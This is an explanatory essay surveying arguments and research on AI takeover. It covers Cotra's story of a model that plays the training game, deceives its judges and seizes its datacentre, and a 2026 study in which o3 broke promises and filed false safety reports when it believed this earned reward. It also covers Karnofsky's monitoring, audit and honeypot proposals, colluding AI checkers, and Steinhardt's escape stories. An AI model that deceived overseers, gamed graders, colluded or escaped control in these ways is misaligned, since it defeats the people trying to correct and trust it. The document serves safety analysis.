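Shlegeris described how an AI could take over its developer's computers but did not argue that it would want to. A month later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who reported to Karnofsky, argued that ordinary training could give an AI that motive. Her post *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* follows one model from the start of its training until it seizes power. By "transformative AI" she means AI that speeds up science and technology enough to radically change the world. She argues that the easiest way to build it would teach a model to deceive its developer, and that the deception would lead to a takeover once the developer's staff could no longer follow the model's work.

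### Magma, Alex and three assumptions

In the story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex. Magma wants Alex to do everything a human scientist can do at a computer, including reading papers, sending email, writing software and training other AI models. Alex is therefore a single-model version of PASTA. It receives an image of a computer screen and responds by pressing keys.

Cotra calls the training method "human feedback on diverse tasks", or HFDT. One large neural network practises many hard tasks, and reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward from human judges or other performance measures. Before this stage, Alex has learned to predict text and video and to imitate what people do at computers. It then solves maths puzzles, plays games, writes programs, answers questions and gives business advice. Alex might earn more reward for a program that runs fast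 and that experts find well written. In some games, Magma might give Alex a chance to cheat unnoticed, and give a much smaller reward for winning by cheating than for losing honestly.

Developers in 2022 already used each part of this method, though on easier tasks and at a smaller scale. Cotra calls it the easiest path because she thought a team with a suitable network, enough computing power and the money to hire many human judges could start training a model like Alex right away.

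Cotra argues that a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold. The "racing forward" assumption is that AI companies keep building the most powerful models they can and do not pause before a model is capable of defeating all of humanity. The "HFDT scales far" assumption is that larger models trained this way on harder tasks eventually do scientific research on their own, without any new kind of training. The "naive safety effort" assumption is that companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday situations but take only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

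Cotra found the assumption about scaling plausible enough to examine and did not defend it in the post. She adopted the other two to settle first what would happen if nobody took special care, and stressed that she was not predicting them. In her experience, arguments about takeover tended to turn into arguments about whether people would build such a dangerous system or ignore the warning signs. She left possible countermeasures to later posts by Karnofsky. But she did worry that these two assumptions might come true. If companies raced one another, the least cautious might make only a naive effort at safety.

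### How training could reward deceit

In the first of the story's five steps, Magma trains Alex to be both capable and "behaviourally safe", meaning that it acts acceptably in every situation the staff can observe or test. When the staff catch Alex deceiving someone, they create new tasks that tempt it to do the same, penalise it for giving in, and then use further tasks to check that the behaviour has gone. Companies used much the same process on their commercial models. Cotra expected Magma's training to work well enough that eventually no test the company could devise would show Alex behaving badly.

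In the second step, the variety and difficulty of the tasks make Alex good at planning. It can work towards distant goals in unfamiliar situations and find solutions nobody expected. Magma encourages this because research depends on it.

Alex then develops what Cotra calls "situational awareness", a set of skills that includes telling oneself apart from the rest of the world, knowing what forces shaped one's behaviour and knowing who has power over one. This awareness comes in degrees, and a video game character has none. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, could say that OpenAI had trained it but could not use such facts consistently. Dogs seem to know that they are less likely to be told off for stealing food when nobody is looking. Alex would be more like a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

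Alex doesn't need great insight to understand this. Magma tells it that it is an AI model, because an assistant that knows this is more helpful. Alex learns what the judges like and overlook from the scores they give. It also has to learn how companies train models like itself, since AI research is part of its job. Magma could try to hide all this, but Alex would then be much less useful.

The fourth step is "playing the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma's researchers, and knowingly disregards what they want whenever that earns more reward, as it can when human judges are wrong. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would earn more reward by keeping quiet. She expected Magma's judges to have similar blind spots. Alex might also flatter them, or make Magma's supply chain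 faster from day to day but more exposed to rare breakdowns, which judges are less likely to notice.

An invented example shows why Magma cannot easily remove the incentive. Suppose Alex's training consists of 1,000 episodes, each worth one point if the judges approve of its answer. The judges are right in 990 episodes, but in the other 10 they approve only of a false answer. A model that is always honest scores 990, while a model that plays the training game lies only in the other 10 and scores 1,000. If Magma then corrects nine of the judges' mistakes, the deceitful model can still score one point more than the honest one by lying in the one remaining episode.

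| Judges' mistakes remaining | Score of an honest model | Score of a model playing the training game |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Correcting all 10 mistakes only makes the honest and deceitful models give the same answers and earn the same reward. Training then does not favor the honest one, and Magma cannot tell from the scores which one it has. Cotra suspected that training would be more likely to produce the deceitful model even then, but did not argue for it.

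The example favours the deceitful model by assuming that it always knows when to lie. With one mistake left, a single lie that the judges catch and mark down would cancel its advantage. Magma could exploit this by staging false opportunities to cheat. Cotra agreed that such traps would make Alex more careful. But she expected Alex to learn things no human knows, and so to recognise some opportunities that Magma could not have staged, such as a security flaw only Alex could find.

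Cotra thought other simple remedies had the same limitation. Magma could hire wiser judges, but Alex would learn what those judges get wrong. It could ask Alex to justify its answers, but judges would reward the justifications they found convincing, which might not be the true ones. These measures would improve Alex's everyday behaviour and probably prevent most ordinary harms, such as prejudiced remarks or deleted files, so a company that cared about safety in general might reasonably think it had done enough.

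### Losing track of the datacentre

Up to this point Alex has done little damage. People also flatter their employers and shape their work to please their assessors, and Cotra did not consider this behavior alone a threat to humanity. The danger comes in the fifth step, when Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research that matters to its business, such as better computer chips, robots and software for training AI.

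The copies work many times faster than people, and their research lets Magma run more and better copies. This is the feedback loop Karnofsky described for PASTA, now running inside one company. Before long, Magma's researchers cannot follow events in their own datacentre. Cotra compares them to a person from 1700 watching a speeded-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can no longer judge the copies' individual decisions, so they base rewards on crude questions, such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

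In the laboratory, Alex got the most reward by giving people roughly what they wanted and cheating occasionally. Now its copies could get more by taking permanent control of their own rewards. How they would do this depends on what they treat as reward. If it is a number stored on Magma's computers, they could seize the datacentre, change the number and defend the building. If it is a score that people enter, they could take those people hostage. If it is people's belief that Alex is doing well, they could show the staff false records of what the copies are doing. Cotra calls this a Potemkin village, a term Shulman also used a year later, and notes that Alex would have written almost all of the datacentre's code by then.

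One reader asked why AI systems would need more than control of the datacentre, or of Magma itself. Cotra explained in another exchange that systems trying to escape human control would in effect be at war with people, who could still destroy the systems' computers. By "takeover" she meant whatever the systems did to ensure that people could not regain control. She was not confident that the systems would go on to kill everyone.

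Magma might get a warning if some copies of Alex acted too early. If its safety effort were naive, as the scenario assumes, Magma would give those copies a large negative reward and train Alex against similar behaviour. Alex would learn to avoid anything that people might discover and punish later. But it would still gain from a quick and complete takeover, because nobody could then change its reward. The punishment would therefore encourage Alex to be patient. Magma could also shut Alex down, but Cotra thought this might be very costly if a competitor was about to use a similar model. Companies do sometimes accept that cost, as OpenAI did with its research model in July 2026.

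Larger models usually cope better with new situations, which makes many of their faults rarer. But in Cotra's story, Alex takes over because it applies what it learned in training so successfully in a new situation. The risk therefore grows as models improve, even as their visible faults decrease.

### What "deployment" means in the post

Cotra divides the story into a "lab setting" and "deployment". In the lab setting, Alex runs only on Magma's servers and uses downloaded parts of the internet. Engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an earlier version. Deployment begins when Magma connects copies of Alex to the internet and lets them affect the outside world directly. Magma continues to train the copies during deployment by rewarding them for the results of their research.

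Magma deploys the copies of Alex on its own computers to do its own research, which is now called internal deployment. Cotra mentions that Alex might also deal with Magma's customers, but the plot does not depend on this. Magma could sell new chips and medicines without giving anyone outside the company access to the model that designed them, so a rule that required safety tests only before public release might never apply to Alex. Magma's own researchers lose track of events, even though they see more of Alex's work than anyone else.

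Keeping a model in-house limits who can use it, but the copies can still affect the world outside the company. They send emails, move money, and order chemicals and synthetic DNA, and they may operate machinery.

The takeover also comes after the period of confinement. Alex deceives its judges throughout the lab phase, but Magma keeps control until it puts the copies to work. The story therefore supports the idea that a model can be dangerous before public release, but not the idea that the danger is confined to training. Branwen's story fits the second idea, because HQU escapes during its first night. Cotra left out an escape from the lab to keep her account simple, but noted that she found one plausible and that the real risk was therefore greater than her story showed.

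Cotra expected training and deployment to be less separate than in her scenario. In what she called her mainline view, AI would improve more slowly, different models would specialise in different work, and companies would train their large models continuously for years, with "no real line between 'deploying today's model' and 'training tomorrow's model'". The most advanced systems would have learned much of what they knew from the work of earlier versions already in use. Magma would have been using weaker models for parts of its research long before Alex.

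Cotra chose the simpler story partly because it made the training game easier to explain, and she believed the argument would mostly apply to the more realistic case. She also considered the simpler story possible, especially if transformative AI came soon, and she put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%. Her mainline view makes it harder to say whether the danger comes before or after release. If a company keeps training a model on the work it does for customers, the internal and released versions are stages of one long process.

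### Would training produce such a model?

Some readers doubted that HFDT could produce Alex. One machine learning researcher put the chance at roughly zero, because scientific research gives little feedback and a single project can take a very long time. The objection was reasonable in 2022, because human feedback had worked best on short tasks with frequent rewards, but it has since weakened somewhat. METR found that by 2026 AI agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that success was easy to check.

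In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), published the same month as Cotra's post, the alignment researcher Alex Turner questions what a model would learn from reward. He imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot discovers that the button controls its training. Turner argues that it has no reason to seize the button, though many people would expect it to, because its training has made it care about rubbish, and pressing the button would teach it to care about pressing buttons instead. He adds that selecting for a trait does not make that trait a goal. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that the aim of their lives.

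Cotra draws a different conclusion from the same comparison with evolution. She agrees that training might give Alex a strange mixture of motives that did not include reward. She compares Magma in that case to a company trying to control an advanced alien species. Whatever the aliens wanted, they could probably get more of it if people could no longer retrain them or switch them off. Even a wish to help people would not have kept Alex honest in training, because an Alex that acted on it openly would have earned less reward. In a discussion of the post, Cotra said that she was agnostic about what the model would value. Her claim about its behaviour was that a model that works out how to earn the most reward would do better in training than one that always does the nice thing.

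Turner's objection still weakens her argument. His robot earns a reward only when it does what its trainer wants, so it never learns to separate the reward from the trainer's wishes. Cotra relies on the episodes in which judges reward a deception, and by Turner's reasoning those episodes would strengthen deceit. But if they are rare, as in the example of 1,000 episodes, most of the training strengthens ordinary honest work. The model might then learn a few bad habits without ever forming a general plan to get reward. In 2025 Turner conceded he had overlooked that language models have already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still does not expect training to produce models that mainly pursue reward for its own sake.

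Others argued that training might favour honesty even if deceit earned slightly more. Lying may be harder than telling the truth, because a liar has to keep track of two versions of the facts. A model might also learn early that deception gets caught and keep an aversion to it later, much as most adults don't steal even when they could get away with it. Some researchers pointed out that neural networks often turn out better than theory predicts.

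Cotra was not persuaded. She noted that people do lie when the stakes are high, as undercover agents do. A model could pick up many other early habits, and she doubted that an aversion to deceit would survive if deceit kept earning more reward. She suspected that networks are surprisingly good at earning high reward, which is different from being what their makers hoped for. These replies are strongest when deceit earns much more than honesty. She accepted that if an honest model earned almost as much as a deceitful one, a natural advantage for honesty might decide the outcome. Correcting nine of the ten mistakes might therefore help more than the table suggests.

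Another difficulty is that Alex learns to earn reward only up to the end of each episode, so it might have no interest in a takeover that took longer. Carl Shulman suggested one answer in a comment on the post. If a company changes old rewards when it discovers cheating, even a model with a short task has a reason to care what happens afterwards. It might want to control its past rewards, or fear that other AI systems would lower them after taking over without its help.

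The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined these questions in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which separated models that want reward within the episode from "schemers", which play the training game to gain power later. Many different goals could lead a model to scheme, and a schemer would behave well on the tests meant to detect it. But scheming might not be a good way to gain power, and the extra reasoning it requires might make a model do worse in training. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25%, if developers used standard methods to train goal-directed AI that was sophisticated enough to scheme. This figure is not directly comparable with Cotra's "more likely than not", which was her estimate of the chance of a takeover, under her assumptions, by a model with either kind of motive.

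### Evidence from 2026

In 2022 Cotra thought she could learn little from experiments, because the models of the time lacked the awareness and creativity to play the training game. She compared such experiments to aliens studying mice to find out whether humans would conquer the aliens. One critic found this position exasperating, since it seemed to put off any decisive test until it was too late to matter. By 2026 researchers could test some of the earlier steps directly.

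Such tests are difficult because a model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to do what its developer intends behave identically as long as the grader and developer agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to teach a model that the two disagree. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code, while the company's leaders prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. Neither style is better, so if both copies follow the grader, they are probably seeking what it rewards. The researchers used training documents rather than stating the preferences in the model's instructions because a capable model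 might have disbelieved the instructions or recognised a test.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders instead, the model's choices changed much less over the run. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

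In a second experiment, the model learned from documents either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse. To get the access it needed for a programming job, it had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the job only by using that tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in another test, in which the model could file false safety reports.

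This is good evidence for part of Cotra's fourth step. Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward, and it sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning before breaking its promise. The method also gave sensible results on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tests, one of which followed the grader far more than the original model did.

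The result does not show that a model would try to take over. It comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the versions of o3 had not had the safety training that a released model gets. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for itself or uses it to protect some other goal, so they leave open Carlsmith's distinction between the two. The late version was also more honest than the early one when it thought the grader rewarded honesty. An optimist might take this as a sign that developers only need to reward the right things. Cotra argued that such good behaviour lasts only as long as people control the rewards. She had predicted that the two sides would go on drawing opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

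Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to remove, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns the same reward as an honest one, the tie shown in the last row of the table. In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they advise developers to look for the tendency during training and not only after deployment. They also describe a late version of o3 that answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, in a request that included a stray note indicating that a grader was rewarding even numbers.

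Part of the fifth step has also come true. AI now writes almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, as Kokotajlo told the Senate subcommittee, so their staff probably understand each part of their systems less well than when they wrote it themselves. The staff are still far from the position of Magma's researchers, because they set the tasks and can stop the work. Claude also took over the coding gradually, through a series of models that Anthropic was also selling to the public, which is closer to Cotra's mainline view than to the story of Alex.

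## Holden Karnofsky on what a careful developer should do, 2022 to 2023

Cotra left the question of countermeasures to Holden Karnofsky, who took up her story in August and September 2022 and asked what Magma should do. His method, which he called "nearcasting", was to answer strategic questions about transformative AI as if it would arrive soon, in a world much like today's. In his nearcast, Magma has good reason to think it can build such AI within a year using Cotra's training method. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to put comparable AI to use.

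Karnofsky expected the real transition to be somewhat slower than in this scenario, which he did not offer as a forecast. He wrote about the near future because it was easier to picture in detail, and because if AI did come soon, people would have little time to think once it was close. He admitted that any nearcast would probably look silly in some ways later. His most generous assumption is Magma's lead, which gives the company time for safety work that it might not have in a closer race.

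### Action risk and inaction risk

In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky starts from a dilemma between two risks. "Action risk" is the risk that Magma might unknowingly train a misaligned AI, put it to work and lose control of it. Magma could avoid this by never building AI that powerful, but it would then face "inaction risk", the risk that another company, perhaps a less careful one, might build it instead.

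Being careful in its own laboratory would not protect Magma from a careless rival, so Karnofsky wanted Magma to use its AI to make the rest of the world safer. The AI could repair security holes before a misaligned system exploited them, do alignment research, and help companies and governments check on one another without revealing their secrets. For this to work, Magma's safe systems and the people behind them would together need to be at least as powerful as the unsafe systems elsewhere, so a cautious company would have to stay among the leading AI developers.

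This gives Magma a reason to use its AI before it is sure the AI is safe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that using the AI now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that six more months of safety work would cut this to 4%. During those months, there is a 25% chance that a rival uses its own AI first, which would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe. If Magma waits, the total risk is 0.25 × 40% plus 0.75 × 4%, or 13%, so waiting is more dangerous than using the AI now. If the rival has only a 10% chance of going first, the total risk of waiting is 7.6%, and waiting is safer.

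The calculation assumes that Magma's AI, if it works as intended, would stop the rival's AI from doing harm, and it relies on Magma's guesses about that rival. A company that wants to go ahead for commercial reasons can easily persuade itself that its competitors are close behind and careless, and they can think the same about it. In his September post, Karnofsky said he could imagine a case for using AI that might well be misaligned if others were about to use something worse. He called this a true last resort and warned that whoever made the decision might be biased towards going first. His nearcast gives Magma at least six months in which a rival is unlikely to appear, so the pressure to hurry should build only as that lead runs out.

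Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked with Kokotajlo on "AI 2027", and a co-author wrote a long response to the August post. They wanted Magma to think less about winning and more about caution, regardless of which developer succeeded first. In a deliberately oversimplified model, they assumed Magma had put a third more resources into alignment than its rival. After testing its own system, Magma still had a 30% chance of concluding that the future would go better if the rival's AI played the decisive role.

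### Precautions inside the company

Karnofsky wanted Magma to search for weaknesses in its own defences throughout training, especially once it began to use powerful AI. He thought Magma should have excellent computer security, use advanced AI to find and fix holes, and perhaps keep models in training off the internet. These measures would limit the damage a misaligned AI could do. They might also make an AI less likely to try to break the rules, or to learn during training that doing so benefits it.

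OpenAI adopted some similar measures after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company reduced standing access rights in its research systems and invested in using models to attack its own defences in simulation. It also extended its monitoring, which had focused on internal deployments and the most advanced reinforcement learning runs and had not covered every job where a model could use tools.

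An AI might also get what it wants by manipulating the staff. Karnofsky worried about persuasion techniques that work as well for false claims as for true ones, and wanted Magma to choose and train its supervisors to resist them. He also wanted Magma to know which people in key positions an AI could blackmail, or could mislead because they did not understand the risks.

Magma should limit how much the AI does on its own. Staff could ask it for a guide to making a new technology, which people and other AI systems would then examine, rather than have it develop and manufacture the technology from start to finish. In Karnofsky's example of a better solar panel, an AI could hand over baffling software and step-by-step orders for factory workers, and assure people that its instructions have always worked before. Or it could explain the engineering well enough for people to work out the rest themselves.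 The second way is slower, but it lets people judge the plan.

He also suggested that Magma might stop its AI from building improved successors that nobody could supervise effectively. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) addresses the same problem and notes that it is still unclear what would count as meaningful human approval. It recommends that developers continue to understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their AI, even as they automate the work, and that they detect internal agents that flagrantly misuse computing power.

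Karnofsky put much of his hope in using AI systems to check one another. An AI might spot a deception that no human would notice, because its abilities would be similar to those of the system it was checking. But people would still have to decide which AI to believe when two disagreed. The AIs doing the checking might also keep quiet in the hope that a successful AI would reward them later. Magma could make this collusion harder by giving its systems different abilities, information and incentives. Karnofsky considered it a major open question whether collusion would defeat the whole approach.

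Karnofsky proposed audits much deeper than ordinary checks. Magma might spend 100 times the usual effort re-examining some AI-written code that had already passed as safe, or go back to early training records with better tools. If an audit found deception, Magma should conclude that its methods were failing and warn others, rather than simply penalise the model and carry on, as it does in Cotra's story. He also thought that methods for reading a model's internal state might be more useful for audits than for training, since a model rewarded for honest-looking internal states might learn to fake them.

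A separate team would keep estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Its members would study the training process, read activity logs from important servers, interview staff, run experiments and hire people with a good forecasting record. AI could help by predicting what the team would estimate a month later, or whether there would be a security breach. The team could at least tell Magma's leaders whether the danger was rising, although it would have no past takeovers to check its estimates against.

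All these precautions depend on people roughly keeping up with the AI. Karnofsky thought none of the precautions would be enough if the AI could reliably fool its supervisors and recognise every test. He found it plausible that Magma could avoid falling that far behind by moving in small steps, for example by running a powerful new program on relatively little computing power at first.

### The $10 million test

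An AI that expects punishment has a reason to delay misbehaving, which weakens both audits and penalties. Karnofsky proposed a test without punishment. Magma, a hypothetical developer, puts an AI into a virtual environment where it is supposed to help less capable AI systems but can also seize control and rearrange the environment as it likes. Magma believes the AI is not advanced enough to escape and take over the real world.

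Magma then promises to spend $10 million running the environment and afterwards shut down both the environment and the AI, whatever the AI has done. An AI that wants control therefore gains nothing from Magma by behaving well, but if it takes over, it gets $10 million worth of computing to use as it pleases. If it does take over, Magma learns that its training has gone wrong.

The AI might still behave well to make Magma trust later models, one of which could take over the real world and reward it. Karnofsky thought this would be an unattractive gamble. He compared the AI to humans who are about to build a utopia across the galaxy when they learn they are in a simulation. The programmers wanted them to stay on Earth but promise to let them build for millions of years. The humans could stay on Earth anyway, hoping to trick the programmers into releasing a similar AI that would build a larger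 utopia outside the simulation. Karnofsky thought they would probably build their utopia inside it instead.

Lifland was not convinced, at least for very advanced AI, and argued that if the analogy shows only that humans would act irrationally, an AI might not make the same mistake. If building is the rational choice, Lifland thought Karnofsky should show it by calculating the expected value. A rough calculation supports Lifland's view. Suppose an AI values control of the world at $100 trillion and control of the test environment at $10 million. It should hold back if doing so adds more than one in ten million to the chance of a later takeover that serves its goals.

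The result changes if the AI cares only about what it controls itself. Karnofsky distinguishes wanting a world with many paperclips from wanting to control many paperclips personally. An AI with the first goal can be patient. If Magma is about to shut down an AI with the second goal for good, that AI gains nothing from a successor's victory unless it expects the successor to bring it back, so it should take what it can get now.

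The AI also has to believe Magma's promise, and it has learned from its earlier training that misbehaviour is penalised. A takeover inside the test would be a clear warning, but Magma would learn much less from good behaviour, because both an aligned AI and a patient misaligned one would behave well.

### An agency to watch unreleased projects

Karnofsky's September post turned to the "deployment problem", the question of how and when to build powerful AI and put it to use. He used "deployment" to mean putting AI to any real work, including work inside Magma, as well as releasing it to customers. He divided the future into three phases. The first lasts until Magma has AI that is transformative and reliably aligned. In the second, Magma has such AI, but others may still use dangerous systems. In the third, the risk of takeover is very low.

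During the first phase, Magma may already have a very powerful model that it does not dare to use. Its internal security has to stop outsiders from stealing the weights and stop the AI from exploiting holes in the company's systems. Theft would make inaction risk much worse, since a less careful group could run the model without doing Magma's safety work. Later work on internal deployment, including *Closing the AI Security Gap* and *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* from the research organisation IAPS, describes the same two threats.

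Karnofsky also imagined an International AI Agency, which he named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be anything from a private charity to a body set up by treaty. It would track projects that might produce transformative AI, check their security and safety practices, and censure or try to shut down dangerous ones. If it had no legal powers, it would need the companies' permission to monitor them. Its influence would come mainly from a reputation for expertise that led governments to normally follow its advice. Firms that rent out computing power might favour the projects it endorsed.

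The agency would have to be selective about what it shared, because evidence that a model is dangerous often reveals how capable it is and might help others build one like it. The agency could share information with careful companies and withhold it from careless ones, though Karnofsky left open how it would distinguish them. If it believed that someone was about to use a catastrophically dangerous system, it could urge governments to stop them by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military force.

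This was already a proposal for outside oversight of unreleased systems, since the agency's work begins in the first phase, before Magma has put any transformative AI to use. Karnofsky did not propose a fixed procedure, such as an inspection before employees could use a new model. Stix and colleagues came closer to one in 2025, when they recommended that companies test for scheming before internal use and give staff different levels of access according to need. They also suggested that companies tell governments about their internal systems in exchange for energy and better security.

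Karnofsky assumed that Magma and the agency were both good actors and trusted each other, which avoids the hardest political questions. A company has commercial reasons to hide its best model, and it has another reason if an agency could have the model shut down. Some American legislators now favour compulsion. CPO Magazine reports that the AI Kill Switch Act was one of several new bills in Congress after the break-in at Hugging Face. It would require developers to monitor their models more closely, and they might have to switch one off if ordered.

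### Two estimates of Magma's chances

Karnofsky gave no exact figure for the chance of a takeover in his nearcast, but he had little sympathy for estimates below 10% or above 90%. Lifland put the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 25%, and was 90% sure that after a few months of full-time thought his estimate would be between 10% and 50%. His co-author put the chance at 56%, with a corresponding range of 42% to 78%. Both estimates assume the conditions of the nearcast, including that Magma is fairly cautious and has at least six months to spare.

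Lifland was more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need AI that fully shared human values. In adding up the ways it might get there, he gave 10% to some unforeseen theoretical insight, and 5% each to a solution from the existing theory of intelligent agents, a collection of practical techniques that turned out to be enough, and a way to find an AI's goals inside the network and change them.

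His co-author assumed an easier requirement, that an AI would only have to try to do what its developers intended. She put the chance of getting such an AI without months of special effort at between 10% and 60%. If that failed, she thought Magma had an even chance of having useful AI assistants for its safety work. She put its chance of success at 50% to 90% with those assistants and only 10% without them. The two estimates therefore differ partly because he and his co-author disagreed about what Magma has to achieve.

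They shared a doubt about Karnofsky's suggestion that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could make it much less attractive. Suppose an AI earns 1 point for each deception that goes unnoticed and loses 2 points for each one its supervisors catch. The supervisors believe they catch half of all deceptions. If they are right, the AI loses an average of half a point per deception, but if they catch only 5%, it gains an average of 0.85 points.

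Supervisors could raise the penalty to 20 points, just enough to make deception unprofitable. But if they mistake one honest answer in ten for a lie, an honest AI that earns 1 point for each of the other nine loses an average of 1.1 points per answer, and does best by doing nothing. A heavy penalty works only if supervisors rarely accuse an honest AI of lying. It also works only if the AI cares about the points, which was Turner's objection to Cotra.

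The two also doubted that people could reliably judge arguments between AI systems. They were unsure that a series of practical fixes would be enough unless Magma also understood why they worked. They compared Magma to the Wright brothers, who tested their gliders as kites and built a wind tunnel, but also spent a long time thinking about how an aircraft could go out of control.

### Where trouble starts in the stories of 2023

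Karnofsky's 2023 story *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes a world that takes few of these precautions. It begins with customer service chatbots, already on sale, that give false information and insult people. Companies train the chatbots to stop, and many observers conclude that the market has taken care of safety.

More serious trouble appears when AI does much of the world's research. Some AI systems write papers on better algorithms with faked data, and people build the supposed improvements into new models before discovering the fraud. Others manipulate the humans who train them. The companies again train against whatever misbehavior they catch.

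The most important scene is an argument inside an AI company. One person wants to build a model ten times larger than any other and points to a chart on which worrying incidents have almost disappeared. The other replies that the models may simply have become better at hiding them, and asks for a pause, stronger security or at least more money for safety research. The first refuses each time because competitors would get ahead. Here a careless company uses the argument from inaction risk to avoid spending anything on safety. Karnofsky had used the same argument a few months earlier to explain why a careful company might press on.

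The developer makes its worst decisions before release, but humans lose control only after companies have put AI to work throughout the economy. AI systems at a bank disable its security so that another AI can steal from it, and eventually AI runs whole companies and countries.

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt wrote four shorter stories about an imagined successor to GPT-4 in 2030. He considered each kind of event moderately unlikely, with a 3% to 20% chance that something like it was possible.

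In the first story, a user asks a released model to collect facts about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Training has given the model a drive to gather information, and weeks of repetition make this drive stronger than its safety training. It breaks into other people's computers to run more copies of itself. In the second story, competing firms hand business decisions to AI and reward it for ruthlessness, until one system sets out to eliminate its competitors.

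In the third story, a government uses AI for a cyberattack, and some copies of the AI lose their restriction to the chosen target and spread across the world's computers. In the fourth, terrorists steal a model and use it to design a virus. Steinhardt found the second and third stories the most plausible and the fourth the least. Two biologists he consulted thought the virus story was probably infeasible as written, but they found other ways of producing a deadly virus more likely.

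In the second story, trouble starts when competing firms let AI they trained themselves make their business decisions. One system then takes over through household robots that people around the world have bought. Steinhardt had considered a simpler version of the first story, in which the model hacks into its own datacentre and can run millions of copies of itself instead of thousands. He rejected it because central servers have many safeguards, which would make such a break-in hard to hide.

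## Plans for AI to do alignment research, 2022 to 2023

Alignment research was one of several protective jobs Karnofsky suggested for Magma's AI. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, had already proposed building an AI mainly for that job in March 2022. He called it a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. It would be aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

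OpenAI later called this an "automated alignment researcher". It has a narrower purpose than PASTA, which would do nearly all scientific work, but the two may be hard to separate. Leike noted that experimental alignment research involves mostly the same daily work as other machine learning research.

### From a blog post to a four-year deadline

Leike doubted that people could solve the whole alignment problem unaided, because humanity can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, and solving alignment completely might not be one of them. But people might still be able to build an AI that could carry the research further. OpenAI's alignment team also had more ideas than people to pursue them, and an AI that did research would let the company make progress on alignment by buying more computing power.

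In August 2022 this became OpenAI's official approach. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike and two colleagues, said the company would train models with human feedback, train models to help people judge the work of other models, and train models to do alignment research. Leike and his colleagues thought OpenAI's models were not yet capable of much research and did not know when they would be.

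In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. A new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It would then use vast amounts of computing power to run this system and align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

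The promise was smaller than it may sound, because AI companies' computing power grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. On one reading of the promise, the team would get 20 of those units over four years, or 5 a year. If the company was using 500 units a year by the end of that period, the team's share would then be 1%.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, or whether most of it might arrive only in the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike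 wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

Before it closed, the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Leike moved to Anthropic, where his team works on how to align an automated alignment researcher. Work on his plan therefore continued, but a practical weakness had become clear. The plan assumes that a company will give safety research enough computing power even when its products need the same chips.

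### Why a modest system might be enough

The plan rests on the idea that checking research is easier than producing it. Leike found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to think of one. If each of a model's ideas independently has a 1% chance of being valuable, 100 ideas have a 63% chance of including at least one that is, and 1,000 almost certainly include one. A model that rarely produces a valuable idea could therefore still be very useful, if it produces many ideas and somebody can recognise the good ones.

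OpenAI needed a system with only human-level ability in the relevant fields, which it expected to be easier to align than one much smarter than people. Such a system could work faster than the best human experts, and many copies could try different things at once. It would help align a somewhat more capable successor, which would do better research and help align the next. In a 2023 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike accepted that nobody knew how to align a vastly smarter AI. He thought that aligning the next generation was a substantially easier problem, and the only one people had to solve themselves.

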